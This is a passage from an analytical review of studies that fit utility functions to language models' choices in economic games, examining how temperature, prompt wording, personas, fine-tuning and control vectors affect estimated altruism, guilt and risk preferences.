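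The researchers tested three open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. For each game they created 500 scenarios with different payoffs, partners and environmental stakes. Each model played 100 of the scenarios ten times each and the other 400 once, at a generation temperature of 0.6. The fifteen elicitation tasks contain 220 choices, including two-option dictator choices, budget lines like Andreoni and Miller's, and divisions of tokens between oneself and an environmental cause. These tasks have no later rounds, so the fit needed only softmax noise and lapses.

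### Equal weight in the tasks, almost none in the games

Abels and colleagues first gave the models no instructions about what to value. In the elicitation tasks, all three models weighted their own money and the recipient's about equally (w was about 0.5), but in all three games w was close to zero. The inequality weight was near zero in both settings, so the guilt parameter fell from about 0.5 in the tasks to about zero in the games.

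Environmental weights were also high in the tasks and much lower in the games, but the drop was less uniform. They were close to zero for every model in the common-pool game but higher in the collective-risk dilemma, and Gemma kept some environmental weight in the public goods game. This gap may reflect how the environmental effects were described. In the tasks, tokens went to a named cause or retired carbon permits, while the games reported the effects in abstract units.

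People's guilt is also lower in strategic games than in individual choices, but the gap in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis was much smaller.

A model might look selfish in a long game because it plans badly, so the researchers also examined final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan. They used the parameters fitted to the elicitation tasks to predict each model's choices in the last round of each game. In all nine combinations of model and game, the model earned more for itself than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept their own payoffs high and left their partners with little.

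An example shows how much the predictions can differ. Suppose a public goods game has one round left, and each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. The partner contributes 5 tokens, the players start with equal totals, and contributions have no environmental effect. If the model contributes x tokens, it earns 10 − x + 0.6x + 0.8 · 5, or 14 − 0.4x. The partner earns 8 + 0.8x.

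| Model's contribution | Model earns | Partner earns | Value if w = 0.5 (elicitation tasks) | Value if w = 0 (games) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 13 | 10 |

The weight from the elicitation tasks predicts that the model will contribute everything, even though this leaves it 6 tokens behind, while the weight from the games predicts that it will contribute nothing. The prediction switches at w = 1/3, well away from both estimates. A model that chose mainly to equalize payoffs would contribute 5 tokens, but the inequality weights are near zero, which gives little support for that explanation.

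Environmental effects can further distinguish the motives. In a one-round game with the same returns and the stakes at a middle setting, each contributed token improves or worsens the environmental outcome by 0.6 units. If contributing harms the environment, a model with w = 0.5 should keep its tokens whenever v is more than a third of m. A model whose utility depends only on its own payoff keeps them whether contributing helps or harms the environment.

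The final-round result rules out bad planning as the whole explanation, but several others remain. The prompt states the partner's rule, which may make the partner seem more like a program than a person who benefits from the money. A model may also treat a multi-round game as something to win. Reasoning could matter too, since Li and Shirado found that reasoning models were less generous in one-shot games. Abels and colleagues set reasoning effort to low for the elicitation tasks but do not report a setting for the games.

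### Instructed preferences

Next, Abels and colleagues wrote prompts telling the models what to value. The prompts covered 23 profiles, each with a different mixture of concern for one's own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. Each profile had numerical targets, but the prompts described its priorities in words. In the self-interested prompt, for example, the model's own material outcome was its priority and other people's outcomes did not affect its decision.

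The researchers then fitted the utility function to the choices. The correlation between the estimates and the targets was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. Averages for particular targets show that the agreement was better for some than for others.

| Weight | Intended | Games | Elicitation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
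| Altruism (w) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism (w) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality (q) | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality (q) | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Inequality (q) | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Money (m) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money (m) | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money (m) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment (v) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The estimates clearly reflected the extreme targets, except for purely material profiles in the elicitation tasks and purely environmental ones in the common-pool game, where v averaged only 0.42. Intermediate targets were much harder to tell apart. In the games, prompts meant to give money a weight of one third produced almost the same estimate as prompts meant to give it a weight of one half. The high correlations therefore depend heavily on the extreme profiles, and they don't show that the method can measure small differences in preference.

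When the prompt specifies whose payoff matters, the elicitation tasks and the games give nearly the same altruism weight. This agreement makes it less likely that the earlier gap, which appeared without such instructions, comes from faulty tasks or a faulty fit. The models seem to behave differently in the two settings when they don't have those instructions.

Clear instructions don't always work this well. Lu and colleagues added a short description of either a self-interested or a moral character to GPT-4o's system prompt, and the model cooperated at high rates in both cases. GPT-4o is much older than the three models here, and Lu and colleagues limited its answers to 20 characters, so it had no room to reason before choosing.

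Abels and colleagues also tested whether the fitted parameters improved predictions for scenarios they had left out of the fitting. The full model did better than a version with fitted preferences, perfect planning and almost no noise. It also did better than a version that held the preferences at their intended values and refitted only the planning and noise parameters, so departures from the instructions were partly systematic.

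The last comparison is weaker evidence for including planning and habit than it looks. The rival version assigns almost no probability to any action except the best one, so adding softmax noise alone might have closed much of the gap. None of the four reported comparisons includes a version with fitted preferences and fitted softmax noise but without short-sightedness, habit and lapses. Supporters of the disposition view, who think payoff weights alone leave out too much, would need a comparison with that version.

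### Predicting a different game

To test transfer between games, Abels and colleagues took all the parameters fitted in one game, including those for planning and noise, and applied them to another game's payoffs without refitting. For comparison, they also predicted choices by assuming that the player perfectly maximized the preferences stated in the prompt.

The transferred parameters usually predicted the model's actual choice at least as often as this perfect player did. The exceptions were Qwen's choices in the common-pool game and Muse's choices in the public goods game when the parameters came from the common-pool game. In every case, the transferred parameters predicted the whole spread of choices better. They also assigned much more probability to the observed choices, but Abels and colleagues point out that the perfect player does badly on that measure because it gives almost no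 probability to any action except its preferred one.

Parameters fitted in the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in both other games, for all three models and on all six measures. Abels and colleagues suggest this is because the dilemma resembles both games. A contribution has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a shared loss, as restraint does in the common-pool game. Parameters from the common-pool game predicted public goods outcomes worse than the perfect player did.

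These transfer results are averages over the 23 instructed profiles and exclude the condition without instructions, which limits what they show about a model's own preferences. A model could follow every instruction exactly but, without instructions, have an altruism weight of 0.9 in one game and 0.1 in another. Its instructed estimates would match across the two games, and parameters fitted in one would predict its choices in the other, even though it had no stable default. High transfer in this design mainly shows that a model applies the same instruction similarly across games.

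For inequality, the estimates from two games were generally closer to each other than to the intended targets, so the models tended to depart from the prompt in similar ways in both games. This goes a little beyond following instructions, and a model may have a consistent way of weighing the priorities it receives. However, each profile had only one wording, which was repeated in every game, so the departures could also come from how the models read that particular text.

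Without instructions, all three models had an altruism weight near zero in all three games. This is some evidence for a default profile, because the rules differed considerably, although the games shared one style of prompt. It doesn't show a profile that distinguishes one model from another, because an average over the models would predict each model's altruism about as well as its own estimate.

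### A different game with one of the same models

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B and seven other models on the centipede game. Two players take turns deciding whether to stop. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn for six turns. The player who stops gets three quarters of the pot and the other gets one quarter. If nobody stops, the players get nothing in one version of the game and split the pot equally in the other.

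The altruism weights can be roughly checked against the threshold at each turn, which is the value of w above which passing is better than stopping. At the first turn, stopping gives the player 30 points and the partner 10. If the player passes and the partner stops, the player gets 20 and the partner 60, so passing is better for anyone with w above 1/6. If the partner also passes, the player can do better still by stopping at the third turn. The threshold rises to 0.30 at the second turn, 0.36 at the third and 0.39 at the fourth. A player with w = 0.5 and no concern for inequality should therefore pass at all four turns, whether or not they expect the partner to stop next.

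On most of the six turns, Gemma stopped almost every time when given no instructions. That implies an altruism weight below about 0.36, which fits its near-zero weight in Abels and colleagues' games but conflicts with the 0.5 from their elicitation tasks. Saponara and colleagues ran the models without reasoning, so extra reasoning can't explain Gemma's selfish play here. But the textbook solution to the centipede game is to stop immediately, and Gemma could have repeated it without weighing anyone's payoff.

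Models from the same developer behaved very differently. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version of the game with an equal final split, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always stopped from the third turn onward. A profile fitted to GPT-5.1 would have predicted GPT-5.4's choices poorly.

The study's main purpose was to make models imitate people. Saponara and colleagues gave each model human participants' scores on social value orientation, a measure of how much weight a person gives to others' outcomes relative to their own. At almost every turn, models given more generous scores were less likely to stop. Providing the scores reduced the average distance from human choices by 25 percent in the version with a zero ending and 36 percent in the version with an equal ending.

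Even so, tossing a coin at every turn matched people's choices better than six of the eight models did in the zero-ending version. Saponara and colleagues also measured the models' own orientation without giving them a score, and found that it changed with the prompt and the order of the options. They conclude that the method's usefulness does not depend on models having stable social preferences, because a model only needs to predict how a person with a given score would play.

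### Training a preference into a model

Researchers can test transfer more strictly when they know which preference they trained into a model. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, which means they trained it further and changed its internal weights. They trained one copy to be purely self-interested. The other had to maximize

U = (1 − κ) · (expected payoff given its beliefs) + κ · (payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

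with the Kantian weight κ set to 0.5.

Each copy received 400 examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. Every example included a worked calculation of the best strategy, assuming that other players cooperate as often as people do. In four fifths of the examples, the researchers chose payoffs for which other motives, such as altruism or dislike of inequality, would have led to a different strategy.

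They then gave both copies six new dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games, and estimated preferences from all the choices together. If training had carried over perfectly, the estimates would match the trained values.

| | Self-interested copy: trained | Self-interested copy: estimated | Kantian copy: trained | Kantian copy: estimated | GPT-4o before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
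| Guilt (β) | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Envy (α) | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Kantian weight (κ) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The Kantian weight came close to its target in the Kantian copy, but guilt remained high in both copies. The self-interested copy also acquired a Kantian weight, although its training examples contained none. Lu and colleagues suggest that the data may not determine this weight well, because both terms of the formula have nearly the same value when a model predicts that others will play as it does.

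The individual choices are more informative than the estimates. In all six dilemmas, the self-interested copy always cooperated as first mover and defected as second mover. Defecting as second mover always earns a selfish player the most, but cooperating as first mover often doesn't. In one dilemma, the copy's stated beliefs implied that it would earn about 28 points by cooperating first and 50 by defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that it cooperated anyway because its training set had many cases where a selfish first mover should cooperate. The copy may have learned the most common answer instead of how to calculate the best one.

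In the trust games, a selfish second mover should never return money. The copy of GPT-4o trained to be self-interested returned it 55 percent of the time, down from 95 percent before training, so training had moved it toward selfishness. But it returned money 24 to 40 percent of the time when keeping everything earned 80 points, and 66 to 82 percent of the time when keeping everything earned 90. Self-interest can't explain why the model returned money more often when it could earn more by keeping it.

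Its responses in the ultimatum game were worse. Offers ranged from 15 to 40 points and a rejection left each player with 10, so a selfish responder should accept any offer.

| Points offered | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested copy accepted | 100% | 100% | 96% | 24% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-4o accepted before training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 54% |

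Training the model to be self-interested in one game made it act with less self-interest in another. If the utility function had carried over, acceptance would have risen to 100 percent.

The Kantian copy gave better evidence that it had learned how payoffs matter. In one dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 45 points each, while one-sided cooperation paid 10 to the cooperator and 90 to the defector. Each player is equally likely to move first, so if everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, they would average 50 points. A Kantian player should therefore defect after the other player cooperates. The copy cooperated in 32 percent of such cases in this dilemma, compared with 100 percent in the other five.

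It was less reliable in the trust games. In two of them, the average payoff would be the same whether everyone returned the money or everyone kept it, so the selfish half of the formula should decide the choice, and it favors keeping the money. But the copy returned the money 30 percent of the time in one game and every time in the other.

### Self-driving cars and prices

Lu and colleagues then tested both copies on tasks that look nothing like the training examples. In one task, the model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it would be to buy a self-driving car that either protects its passengers at all costs or saves as many lives as possible, even if that means sacrificing its passengers. The prompt told the model to imagine riding with either a family member or a coworker.

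| Likelihood of buying | Self-interested copy | Kantian copy | GPT-4o before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving car, with family member | 20 | 66 | 66 |
| Life-saving car, with coworker | 88 | 67 | 71 |
| Protective car, with family member | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| Protective car, with coworker | 1 | 2 | 21 |

Lu and colleagues consider the self-interested copy's answers consistent with self-interest because it became less willing to buy the life-saving car when a family member was at risk. But the model is a passenger in both cases, so a purely selfish buyer should want the protective car whoever else is inside. The self-interested copy was almost never willing to buy the protective car, and was less willing than GPT-4o had been before training.

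The paper also cites the Kantian copy's steady answers for the life-saving car as a sign of its training, but training may have had little to do with them, because they are within about five points of the original GPT-4o's.

In the other task, two copies of the same agent repeatedly set prices as competing firms. In a single round, two selfish firms would each charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.93. One version of the prompt emphasized long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploring lower prices. Each pairing played three runs of 300 rounds per prompt.

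| Average price in the last 20 rounds | Profit-focused prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested copies | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Kantian copies | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The Kantian copies charged the least under both prompts, which Lu and colleagues interpret as consistent with Kantian preferences. But their own utility function predicts that Kantian firms will charge more than selfish ones. It counts only a firm's own profit, and if both firms charge the same price, that profit is highest at the monopoly price, so asking "what if everyone did this?" should push prices up. With their demand function and κ = 0.5, the equilibrium price for a single round is about 1.71, compared with 1.47 for selfish firms. Under the competitive prompt, the Kantian copies charged less than even selfish firms would.

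## Whether the estimates survive resampling, temperature and rewording

A model's fitted parameters should also hold when a researcher asks the same question again, changes the temperature or rewords the prompt without changing the game. Temperature is the easiest to analyze because we can calculate its expected effect on one-token answers in advance.

### Temperature as the scale of the noise

The random-utility rule for one-token answers, mentioned earlier, follows from a short proof by Buchanan and Foster. Let u_i be the model's score for option i, and τ the generation temperature. Imagine a chooser who adds a random shock to each score and takes the option with the highest total:

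U_i = u_i + τ · ε_i

The shocks ε are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a draw below z is exp(−exp(−z)). Option i wins if every rival's total is lower. If option i's own shock is e, and we write t for exp(−e), rival j falls short with probability exp(−t · exp((u_j − u_i)/τ)). Multiplying these probabilities together and averaging over all values of e gives

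P(i) = ∫ exp(−K · t) dt from 0 to infinity = 1/K, where K = sum over all options j of exp((u_j − u_i)/τ)

Rearranging gives 1/K = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ), where the sum is over all options. Language models pick their next token with this softmax rule, so the token scores act as utilities and the temperature sets the size of the noise.

Suppose a model's score for an equal split is 1 higher than its score for a selfish one. At a temperature of 1, it picks the equal split with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73 percent. At 0.5, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88 percent. The scores are the same in both cases, because the software divides them by the temperature only after the network has computed them.

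The guilt parameter β measures how strongly the gap between the players affects the score, relative to the model's own payoff. Halving the temperature doubles how strongly both affect the choice, so their ratio doesn't change. Refitting the utility function to choices sampled at the lower temperature should therefore give half the noise λ and the same α and β.

This works only if the data can separate λ from the other parameters, and plain dictator offers can't. If a higher temperature doubled the noise in Mistral Small 3.1's offers but the fit returned the same λ, Cook and colleagues' estimates of guilt and envy would fall from 1.53 and 2.09 to about 1.0 and 0.8, even though the model's preferences hadn't changed.

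Passing the temperature test would also be weak evidence of a stable profile. The scores for a one-token answer are the same at every temperature, so a formula that fits them will pass even if rewording the prompt would change them completely. A failure would show that the formula doesn't fit, or that the software did something besides applying softmax, such as discarding unlikely tokens. Buchanan and Foster suggest refitting at several temperatures, but they report results only at temperature 1.

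### Reasoning before the choice

Many of the studies of social games don't meet the one-token condition. An offer such as 0.45 usually takes several tokens, and many prompts request reasoning as well. If the model reasons first, the probability of a choice is a sum over all the texts that could lead to it:

P(choice) = sum over all texts of P(text) · P(choice given that text)

When a model reasons before choosing, temperature changes how likely each line of reasoning is, and this can reverse an apparent preference. Suppose a model can open its reasoning with one of four words. One leads to an argument about fairness and always ends in an equal split. The other three lead to different arguments for self-interest and always end with the model keeping everything. The fairness word has a score of 1 and the others have a score of 0. At a temperature of 0.5, the model splits equally 71 percent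 of the time. At a temperature of 1, it does so 48 percent of the time, because the three selfish openings are together more likely than the fair one. A researcher would fit a β above 0.5 at the lower temperature and below 0.5 at the higher one.

Reasoning can also change the estimates at a fixed temperature. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models reason before choosing between investments, fitted risk aversion fell by about 45 percent in two and rose by about 25 percent in the other two.

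### Stable rankings and unstable strength

Calling the scores utilities is useful only if they reflect the same preferences across prompts. Buchanan and Foster tested this by having twelve models, seven open-weight and five proprietary, choose with a single token between investments with different expected returns and risks.

The models' rankings were largely consistent. Every model preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both. Pairwise choices rarely formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The share of choice sets without a cycle ranged from 86 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100 percent for several other models.

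The strength of the preferences was much less stable. When options A and B were the same investment, nine of the twelve models chose one label at least 95 percent of the time on average. Adding a third investment worse than both also changed the relative odds of choosing the first two, although it should have been irrelevant. Five models scored below 0.5 on Buchanan and Foster's index, where 1 means the odds didn't change and 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three.

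Buchanan and Foster gave the open-weight models each pair of investments twice, with the positions swapped, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times, and so a different investment. This never happened when one investment was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14 percent of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42 percent of pairs designed to be about equally attractive.

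These figures concern risk and may not carry over to sharing. The closest social result is from Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, where the order of the two actions strongly affected Qwen3-14B's choices, even though the model had looked far from indifferent.

Buchanan and Foster also gave the open-weight models the same investments in three wordings: the original conversational prompt, a compact table, and a version with neutral synonyms, such as "select" instead of "choose".

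| Fitted risk aversion (times 1,000) | Original | Compact table | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Every estimate is positive, so all seven models come out as risk-averse each time. But Llama 3.1 8B goes from the second most risk-averse model to the least when the same numbers appear in a table. The rank correlation with the original wording is 0.57 for the synonyms and only 0.14 for the table. Gemma 4 31B's estimate hardly changes, so some models do have a risk parameter that stays stable under rewording, but the original prompt alone is not enough to identify them.

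### Temperature in the ultimatum game

*When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, a Heidelberg discussion paper by Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025), reports the largest temperature comparison in a social game. They had 17 open-weight models divide €40. The proposer chose between €20 each and a split of €32 for itself and €8 for the responder, and the responder accepted or rejected the unequal split. Most prompts also described a personality, at one of five levels from cooperative to ruthless. They ran everything at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8.

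Between the two temperatures, each model's rate changed by an average of 3.9 percentage points for proposers and 4.9 points for responders, ignoring the direction of the change. The average rate of fair offers differed by only 0.2 points, but that figure is uninformative because a lower temperature should raise rates above 50 percent and reduce rates below 50 percent, and these changes cancel out.

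These changes are smaller than the one-token rule would predict for an undecided model. The rule should hold at least roughly for models that don't reason first, because the prompt asked for the decision before the justification. Under the rule, a model that makes fair offers 60 percent of the time at temperature 0.8 should make them about 84 percent of the time at 0.2.

Temperature had little effect on most models, probably because they already answered each prompt consistently. Ferraz and colleagues pooled the five personality levels, and several models were always fair at the cooperative levels and always selfish at the ruthless ones. Such a model can have an overall rate of 60 percent even if it gives the same answer every time it sees a given prompt. The main exception was an uncensored version of Llama 2, whose rates changed by 17 points as proposer and 27 as responder.

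The result is reassuring for anyone comparing studies that used different temperatures. But it can't show whether α and β stay fixed across temperatures, because Ferraz and colleagues fitted no utility function and offered only two possible splits.

The wording of the prompt mattered far more than temperature. The share of fair offers fell from 91 percent when the prompt described the most cooperative personality to 17 percent when it described the most ruthless. In the journal version, *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026), the personality descriptions account for 37 percent of the variation in offers, and the effect of temperature is negligible.

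### A hundred samples are not a hundred subjects

Ferraz and colleagues describe each condition as 1,000 independent agents. In the journal version, they report that models made fair offers 49.1 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 48.9 to 49.3. The interval is narrow because they treat about 170,000 answers as independent, but the answers come from 17 models, whose rates of fair offers ranged from 2 to 94 percent. If the standard deviation across models was 25 percentage points, a 95 percent interval for the average across models would be about 13 points on either side, more than 50 times as wide as the published one.

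Ferraz and colleagues also conclude from the 49.1 percent that models are more selfish by default than people, who made fair offers 81 percent of the time. But this average covers only prompts that assigned a personality, including the ruthless ones. The 2025 average was 52.6 percent and, judging by its number of observations, probably also included the runs without a personality. If so, the two averages imply that models with no assigned personality made fair offers about 70 percent of the time, and that most of the gap between models and people comes from the personalities in the prompts.

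The same problem arises with a single model, and we can calculate how much the wording adds to the uncertainty. If a researcher tries W wordings and collects n answers to each, the standard error of the model's average gift is

√(V_wording/W + V_answer/(W · n))

V_wording is the variance of the average answer across wordings, and V_answer is the variance of answers to the same wording. The table assumes both standard deviations are 10 percentage points.

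| 100 answers, collected as | Standard error if we ignore wording | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 answers to one wording | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 answers to each of ten wordings | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| One answer to each of 100 wordings | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Even with 10,000 answers to one wording, the standard error would still be 10 points. Many of the small standard errors in this literature are therefore correct for one prompt but far too small for a claim about the model. For example, the fitted risk aversion of Ministral 3 8B was 11.4 under one wording, with a standard error of about 0.3, but 4.3 under both other wordings.

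Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a study of eleven models' questionnaire answers and behavior. They used standard errors that allow for related observations, and resampled whole models where they wanted to generalize across models. They also tested whether behavior repeated across separate conversations. It repeated almost perfectly on a test of implicit bias, partly on a test of honesty and not at all on a test of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). None of their tasks was an economic game, but the results are a reason to test each kind of behavior separately instead of assuming that a model is either stable or unstable in general.

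Samples also differ from people in that one sample has no lasting link to another. Somebody who gives nothing in a dictator game today will probably give little tomorrow, but each conversation with a model is an independent draw. In a laboratory, one can correlate dictator and ultimatum answers because each pair comes from the same person. Pairing a model's seventh dictator answer with its seventh ultimatum answer would be arbitrary, so a correlation calculated from such pairs would be meaningless.

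An average can also describe a choice that a model never makes. If a model gives nothing in 50 conversations and half in another 50, its average gift is 25 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 20 to 30 percent, but no single gift falls in that range. The best-fitting guilt parameter is 0.5, which describes a chooser who is indifferent among all gifts from nothing to half. That chooser would give 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent about two thirds of the time, while the model never gives those amounts. A mixture of two parameter values, one on each side of 0.5, would fit much better. Researchers can spot the problem by plotting the individual gifts before fitting anything.

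### Who is speaking

Cook and colleagues' dictator prompts provide the most detailed evidence on how wording affects choices in a social game. The table gives mean offers calculated from their regressions, averaged over prompts with and without a request for a rationale.

| Model | Advising Player A | Pot divided "between us" | Playing as Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
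| Mistral v0.3 | 43% | 48% | 48% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5% | 28% | 50% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4% | 19% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2% | 47% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the adviser prompt, Player A's goal is to maximize points, so the correct offer is near zero. OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 still recommended giving away about half. Their offers are among the steadiest in the table, partly because the models did not act on that goal.

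The other two prompts are a fairer test, since neither states a goal and the payoffs are the same. Six of the ten models changed their offers by less than 10 percentage points between these prompts, but Mistral Small 3.2 changed its offer by 22 and Mistral Small 3.1 by 28. Eight of the ten models offered between 44 and 54 percent as Player A, so rewording the prompt changed the two Mistral Small models' offers by more than the largest difference among those eight. Khan and colleagues' work on cultural values suggests comparing the effect of rewording with the differences between models, and here that comparison favors the prompt view.

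Whether a model leans toward equal sharing or toward keeping the money is much more stable than the size of its guilt parameter, β. If a model rarely gives away more than half, its fitted β is above 0.5 when its average offer is above 25 percent. By that standard, every model except Mistral Small 3.1 stays on the same side of 0.5 under both prompts, which is nine of the ten.

However, the recipient is the user who wrote the prompt in the "between us" version and an anonymous Player B in the other, so the two prompts are not perfectly equivalent. Human experiments suggest that people give more when they feel closer to the recipient, but the Mistral Small models gave less to the user than to Player B.

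### Dividing money without calling it that

Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game. In one version, a landlord can offer a tenant a rent reduction, but will get the full rent from somebody else if the tenant refuses. In another, a traveler can sell leftover yen to a friend or acquaintance at a discount, or exchange it for its full value. As in the original game, the chooser makes the most money by giving nothing away.

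| Average share given up | Playing as Player A | Rent reduction | Discount on yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 54% | 23% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 48% | 24% | 13% |
| Phi 4 | 45% | 16% | 51% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 44% | 21% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 12% | 0% |

Most of these figures fit Cook and colleagues' conclusion that disguising the game makes models more self-interested. There are two exceptions: Phi 4 suggested selling the yen at about half price, and Gemma 3 became more generous when it was a landlord. In the yen version, asking OLMo 2 for a rationale cut its discount by 21 points, although the same request barely changed its offers in the ordinary game.

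Cook and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and concluded that part of the shift occurs because the disguise draws models away from the academic literature on these games. If so, the equal splits in the ordinary version partly reflect what models have read about dictator and ultimatum games. But the disguised versions bring in other background knowledge. A rent reduction of 50 percent would be extraordinary, so an offer of 20 percent may reflect what a model has read about rents.

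### Personas, system prompts and control vectors

Cook and colleagues next told models to think like one of 60 invented Americans, with details such as age, occupation and hometown. They collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. The choice of persona explained 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6 percent for any of the other six models.

Gemma 3's offers also changed by 18.5 percentage points depending on whether the persona appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. The other models' offers changed by at most 3 points. Moving the same text barely changes the prompt's meaning, so Gemma 3's shift is hard to explain as a response to a different decision.

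Personas can change a model's explanation without changing its choice. When assigned the persona of an experienced accountant, Mistral Small 3.1 still offered 45 percent, but it justified the offer by citing professional values. Similarly, Ferraz and colleagues found that as responders were assigned more ruthless personalities, their justifications mentioned fairness less and personal gain more, but their acceptance rates rose and then fell, staying between 69 and 92 percent.

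Their proposers responded much more strongly, probably because the descriptions addressed the choice directly. The most cooperative description told the model to put fairness above personal gain, whereas those of the invented Americans listed jobs and hobbies. The proposers' results are therefore better evidence that models follow instructions than that the models' own preferences are unstable.

System prompts that don't tell the model what to value test its default better than prompts that do. Most of the models Einwiller and colleagues tested kept splitting evenly under varied system prompts. This supports a stable default, although a fixed habit of splitting evenly would produce the same result.

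Cook and colleagues built a control vector from pairs of prompts about a currency trader that differed in only a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent". They recorded the difference in the model's internal activity between the two prompts, then added a multiple of that difference to its activity while it answered another prompt.

The vector came from the currency-trading prompts, but it also changed offers in the ordinary dictator game, moving them toward zero when pushed in one direction and toward half when pushed in the other. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 approached an equal split. This is the best evidence in the paper that a model represents something about fairness or self-interest in the same way across different descriptions, which prompts alone could not show.

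The shared direction is not yet evidence of a stable preference. It might represent a tendency to write words such as "equal", as Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest. A model could also have the same direction in every prompt but start at a different point along it in each one. It would then make different offers in the ordinary game and the currency game, even though a vector could still shift both offers.

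### A different description or a different decision

A defender of the utility view can reply that selling yen is a different decision from sharing a windfall, even if the payoffs match. In the dictator prompt, the players must divide a pot, which suggests that both have some claim to it, whereas the traveler owns the yen and nobody expects a seller to give away half.

This reply is reasonable, but we can test it. If models respond to what a description implies about ownership and relationships, a relationship that matters to people should also affect their answers. Cook and colleagues varied the relationship in the yen version, where the buyer was either a best friend or an acquaintance. The average discount differed by no more than about 2 percentage points in any of the five models, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The same models did change their answers when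 a pot of money was redescribed as a currency exchange.

The effect of context also differs between models. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 gave up more when selling yen than when setting rent, and the other three gave up less. A utility function that includes context would therefore need separate context effects for each model. Those effects would count as part of a stable preference only if they also predicted choices under a new description of the game. Cook and colleagues fitted their utility function only to the ordinary game.

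The reply also doesn't apply to changes that leave the decision the same, such as reversing the order of the two actions or moving a persona from the system prompt to the user's message. Reversing the order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points, and moving the persona shifted Gemma 3's offers by 18.5.
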